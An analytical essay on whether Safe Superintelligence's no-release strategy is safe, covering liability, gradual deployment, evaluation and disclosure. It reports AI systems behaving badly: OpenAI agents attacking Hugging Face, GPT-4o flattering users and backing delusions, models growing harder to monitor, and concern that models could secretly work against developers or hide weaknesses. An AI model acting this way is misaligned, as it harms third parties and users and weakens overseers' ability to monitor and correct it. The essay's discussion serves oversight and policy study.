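A lab with no products has less to lose from an accident or a near miss. It has no customers who might cancel their contracts, and outsiders are less likely to hear about a near miss. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) does have a founder with a reputation to protect and a name that would become embarrassing after an accident. People harmed by its model could also sue, but they could recover only what the company has.

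The size of a company affects how much it has to fear from the courts. Suppose a lab worth $32 billion, SSI's last known valuation, takes a 1% risk of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the owners can lose only the value of the lab, so their expected loss is at most $320 million. A company worth $1 trillion could have to pay the full $500 billion, so its expected loss is $5 billion, and it has more than 15 times as much financial reason to prevent the accident. This advantage comes from the company's value, so a commercial start-up would lack it. The advantage also disappears if the harm is so great that no company could pay for it or no court would be left to order payment.

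Fines give large companies much less reason to be careful than a regulator's power to stop a sale or damage their reputation. The maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of SB 53 equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. A regulator can more easily stop sales or damage a reputation when the company has customers.

Customers may not reward safety much. They notice when a model refuses a request or costs too much, but they may never learn about the danger it poses to other people. In July, early in the third quarter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Zvi still thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, mainly because people disliked several of Anthropic's models and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. One quarter is weak evidence, especially since many customers may have been tied to contracts, but it suggests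 that a lab can have an embarrassing safety failure and still gain on its competitors by releasing a better model.

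## What outsiders learn when nothing is released

Customers find faults in a lab's models, even if they may not reward the lab for safety. This is one reason many AI developers prefer to release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, instead of building a very powerful one in private. Gradual release lets a lab correct faults while its models are still fairly weak. It also gives schools, companies and courts time to adapt, and lets governments see what exists before they have to decide what to do about it.

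### The case for gradual release

OpenAI published an influential early statement of this policy in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that releasing weaker systems first would keep the world from having only one chance to get a powerful one right. Lawmakers and the public would have time to understand the technology, and OpenAI would learn from experience. He added that the company might change course if the dangers of release outweighed the benefits. The policy also suited OpenAI commercially, since ChatGPT had just become very popular, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

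In the November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel made the case to Sutskever by comparing AI with aircraft and Linux, a free operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux have become much harder to find. Patel thinks this is mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of another engineering discipline that had made its products safer mainly by thinking about how to make them safe.

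The comparison works for failures that people can see and survive. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and improve other planes. A serious enough failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it. Gradual release is supposed to avoid this by keeping the early failures small, so it depends on the early models being weak.

Sutskever moved towards gradual release for a different reason. He thinks even most people who work on AI can't imagine future AI, much as a young person can't really imagine old age and, after talking about it, returns to a reality where they aren't old. In his view, reading an essay about a powerful system conveys much less than watching one work, so "you've got to be showing the thing." He expected governments and the public to want to act once AI was visibly powerful, so he had come to attach more importance to deploying it "incrementally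 and in advance."

Patel wants people to use a model so that they find its faults. Sutskever wants them to see it so that they take its power seriously, which doesn't require a general release. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power had recently become undeniable, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which only about 50 organisations could use. He runs the company that built it, so he isn't a neutral judge. But if he is right, SSI could achieve much of what Sutskever wants with a demonstration and a few trusted users.

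### What users found in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. Users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

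OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The model generally did well on the company's standard test questions, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the trial users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

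The sycophancy in GPT‑4o is good evidence that wide use exposes faults that testing misses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and they made the problem obvious in about two days. Wide use also exposes rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a lab that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing one. The same model would give about 500 dangerous answers if 500 million people had one conversation each. A lab can run millions of automated tests, but only on subjects it has thought to include.

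The episode is weaker evidence against a lab with no products than it first appears. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped cause the flattery, because people tend to reward agreement. A lab without users couldn't have made that mistake. Some testers had also noticed something wrong, so a more cautious company might have caught the problem without a release. And although users can easily notice flattery, no customer would see a weakness that a model had hidden in the lab's own training code.

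### Whether the lessons carry over

A lab's lessons from a weak model may not apply to a much stronger one. OpenAI's tests, which were built for models that worked for short periods, missed what its long-horizon model would do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so a monitoring method that worked on earlier models could fail on the next one.

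This objection is particularly strong for SSI. Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thinks nobody yet knows how to build what comes next. If SSI's system works on a different principle, SSI may learn little about its faults from years of complaints about ChatGPT. But such a system would also have no track record, which is a reason to try weak versions first. Some lessons are also about the company rather than the model. In 2025, OpenAI found out how long it takes to withdraw an update and which warnings it had been ignoring. Both would be useful for a lab to know before it releases something dangerous.

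Releases can also increase competition. Sutskever told Patel that when one company makes an advance, another usually scrambles to produce something similar. The effect depends on how surprising the release is. Rivals would learn very little from another slightly better chatbot, but a new kind of AI would give them the hint that Sutskever described. SSI may therefore have a better reason to stay silent than an ordinary lab, though governments would also have more reason to want to know about such a system.

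### How large the first step would be

Sutskever told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release, so the only question was what SSI would release first. He left that question open, and it is the one that matters most for safety.

A lab can release a series of increasingly capable models, or it can release one model to more and more people. Suppose a level 10 model could cause a catastrophe and a level 6 model could not. A lab that releases levels 6, 7, 8 and 9 first can make its early mistakes with models that do limited damage. A lab that starts at level 10 could begin with 100 users and multiply that number by ten every month, reaching 10 million after five months. It would find many jailbreaks and rare faults along the way, but its first 100 users would already have a model that could cause a catastrophe.

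The size of the step for the rest of the world depends on what other labs have released. If they have released a level 9 model, SSI's first model is only one level above what people already know. SSI would then benefit from its rivals' gradual releases, which would have let customers find many of the faults and given institutions time to adapt. If the best public model is at level 6, nobody has had that preparation. A straight shot is therefore safest when SSI isn't far ahead of the labs that release models.

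The step would be harder to measure if the system were like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, as Sutskever describes it. It would know little on its first day, so the first step might look small. But Patel guessed that a new employee at SSI becomes productive within about six months. A system that learned as quickly in many jobs at once, and combined what its copies learned, could become far more capable in that time. Releasing it in stages would help only if SSI could stop the learning between stages and check the result. Sutskever said it would help to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, but he wasn't sure how.

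### What a release triggers

When a large commercial lab releases a model, it normally publishes a report on the model's abilities and risks. The figures on Mythos 5 and biological weapons came from such a report. Outside evaluators may test the model before launch. Afterwards, anyone with an account can test it without the lab's permission, so this is the check the lab can control least.

External tests have serious limits, though. Evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure the results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

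Pre-launch tests also come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests don't cover a company's procedures either, such as whether its monitors watch every use of a model. A no-product lab that skips these tests therefore loses less information about the dangers of internal use than about public misuse.

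Without a release, outsiders depend on what the law requires and what the lab chooses to say. Under California law, SSI would still have to report certain incidents if it had a frontier model, but it would not have to publish a model report. In August 2026, 机器之心 noted that SSI had no public research results after two years, and that its website had long contained little more than a short mission statement and a recruitment link. SSI is not alone in disclosing little. According to Singh, only slightly more than half of the 29 neolabs in *The Economist*'s count had published any code.

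*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* speculates that SSI has no great ideas that its rivals lack, and that its secrecy conveniently hides this. It also argues that SSI could describe its ideas in general terms without revealing enough for others to copy them. The second point is more persuasive. A lab could behave as SSI does whether or not it had a brilliant idea, so SSI's silence is hardly evidence either way.

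### Unreleased models in 2026

Commercial labs also keep their best models private for a time. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely inside the company late in the model's development, after 24 hours of alignment tests. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its products in the weeks before it announced the model in April would have missed its most capable system.

In October, OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems (mentioned in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundup, *AI #190*). The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was also unreleased.

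Outsiders learned about two of these models because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to show what they could do, and about the prototype because Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that OpenAI then traced to its own agents. Neither would happen with a lab that doesn't want publicity and whose models haven't attacked anyone. A straight-shot lab could also keep a private lead for years, while a commercial lab's lead tends to be temporary because the lab eventually wants to sell what it has.

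### What a lab could disclose without a release

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed 15 things that developers should disclose about models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or producing training data. They considered including these disclosures in the report that accompanies a new model, but preferred a separate document published at regular intervals because a lab keeps using models internally between launches. Only the separate document would work for a lab that launches nothing.

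Charnock and colleagues did not analyse how much staff time the items would take, so the last two columns of the table are rough guesses for a lab of 50 people with no products. Charnock and colleagues would ask for the four items marked "priority" first, because they expect these to bring large benefits at little cost or risk to the company.

| What the lab would disclose | Work for a lab of 50 | Secrecy it would give up |
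|---|---|---|
| How its internal models relate to its public ones | Almost none, since it has no public ones | Almost none |
| Scores on a few tests of AI research and coding ability | Days or weeks for each major model | How good its models are |
| Share of its internal AI use that runs on such models | A few hours, if it keeps usage records | Whether it relies on its own models |
| How its internal models' abilities differ from those of public models (priority) | Some testing against other labs' models | Whether it is ahead, and in what |
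| The kinds of work its models do | An hour or two | A rough outline of its research |
| How long its models work without human direction | A few days to collect records | How far it has automated its research |
| Share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how (priority) | A system for recording changes and reviews | Little |
| Its safeguards (priority) | A few days of writing | Details that could help someone get around them |
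| How it has tried to break those safeguards | Weeks of specialist work, if it hasn't yet tried | Known weaknesses |
| Scores on tests of misaligned behaviour and of how easily people can monitor the model | Possibly months, if its models need new tests | Hints about how its models reason |
| What staff may not use the models for | A day | Almost none |
| Rules for staff and ways to report incidents | A few days | Almost none |
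| What worrying behaviour it looks for, and how it would respond (priority) | Weeks, if it has no plan yet | Some details of its monitoring |
| How it reviews and updates these practices | A day | Almost none |
| Roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are | An hour | A little help for spies |

The lab would update its answers every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. If two people spent 13 weeks on the first report and two weeks on each of the next three, the first year would take 38 person-weeks, or less than 2% of the working time of 50 people. Charnock and colleagues also expect most of the work to come at the start, but they assume that a developer already has test results and model reports to draw on. A lab that has never released anything may have to produce them first.

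None of the 15 items requires the lab to explain its training method. The test scores and the comparison with public models would reveal the most to rivals, since either could show that SSI had found something new. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a general summary and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators, which would let SSI tell a regulator that it was well ahead without telling OpenAI.

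A regulator would still have to trust the answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to check without access to the models, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. One of their reasons is that SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, which people can later use to check the company's claims. A no-product lab doesn't have to publish one, so this argument is weaker for SSI.

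OpenAI has tried a simpler disclosure, publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It wants labs to develop shared safety standards around this measure and other tests, partly because it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. SSI could probably calculate its own system's perplexity in a day, if labs agreed on the test text and the system works by predicting text. If SSI published the result, outsiders would learn roughly how capable the system was, but very little about how it worked.

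### Evaluators inside the lab

A lab can also let outsiders check its claims in person. In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman made their pledges, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described the commitment as employee-like access to a company's training, testing and deployment. There was already evidence that such visits can find faults without a product launch. Earlier that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.

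Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, however, was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

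OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers. The research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

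The terms fall short of employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved in advance. One critic told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also has a say in who joins many of the assessors' teams. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but the terms themselves support much of the criticism.

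Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was happier with the choice of partners, though he too thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's publication terms, which give the evaluators some real protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

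The same arrangement would be a heavier burden for SSI. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. At SSI, six visitors would amount to about one for every eight employees. If each took up two hours of staff time a day, SSI would lose the work of one and a half people, or 3% of its staff, compared with 0.03% at a lab of 5,000. SSI could reduce the burden by starting with two evaluators and a shorter visit.

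SSI would also have more trouble keeping its secrets. OpenAI can show METR one training run without revealing its other projects, while a lab of 50 people with one main idea may not be able to do that. METR also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so SSI would be admitting people who deal closely with its rivals. Waiting periods between assignments, which OpenAI's protocols provide for, could help, but evaluators would still remember what they saw. SSI did let Nvidia look at its research before Nvidia invested, so it is willing to take some risk of this kind when it has enough to gain.

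So far SSI has had little outside reason to do so. OpenAI's programme came after its agents had attacked another company in public view, and it also counts towards OpenAI's commitments under September's White House accord. SSI did not sign that accord, which is voluntary. Its signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia.

Apollo proposes that a developer state its safety claims and let evaluators try to verify or refute them. This approach would suit a small, secretive lab like SSI. SSI could begin by stating whether it has trained any model with more than 10^26 operations. Two evaluators could probably check this in a few weeks from records of the lab's computer use, without learning much about its methods. California would then know whether its frontier AI law applies to SSI.
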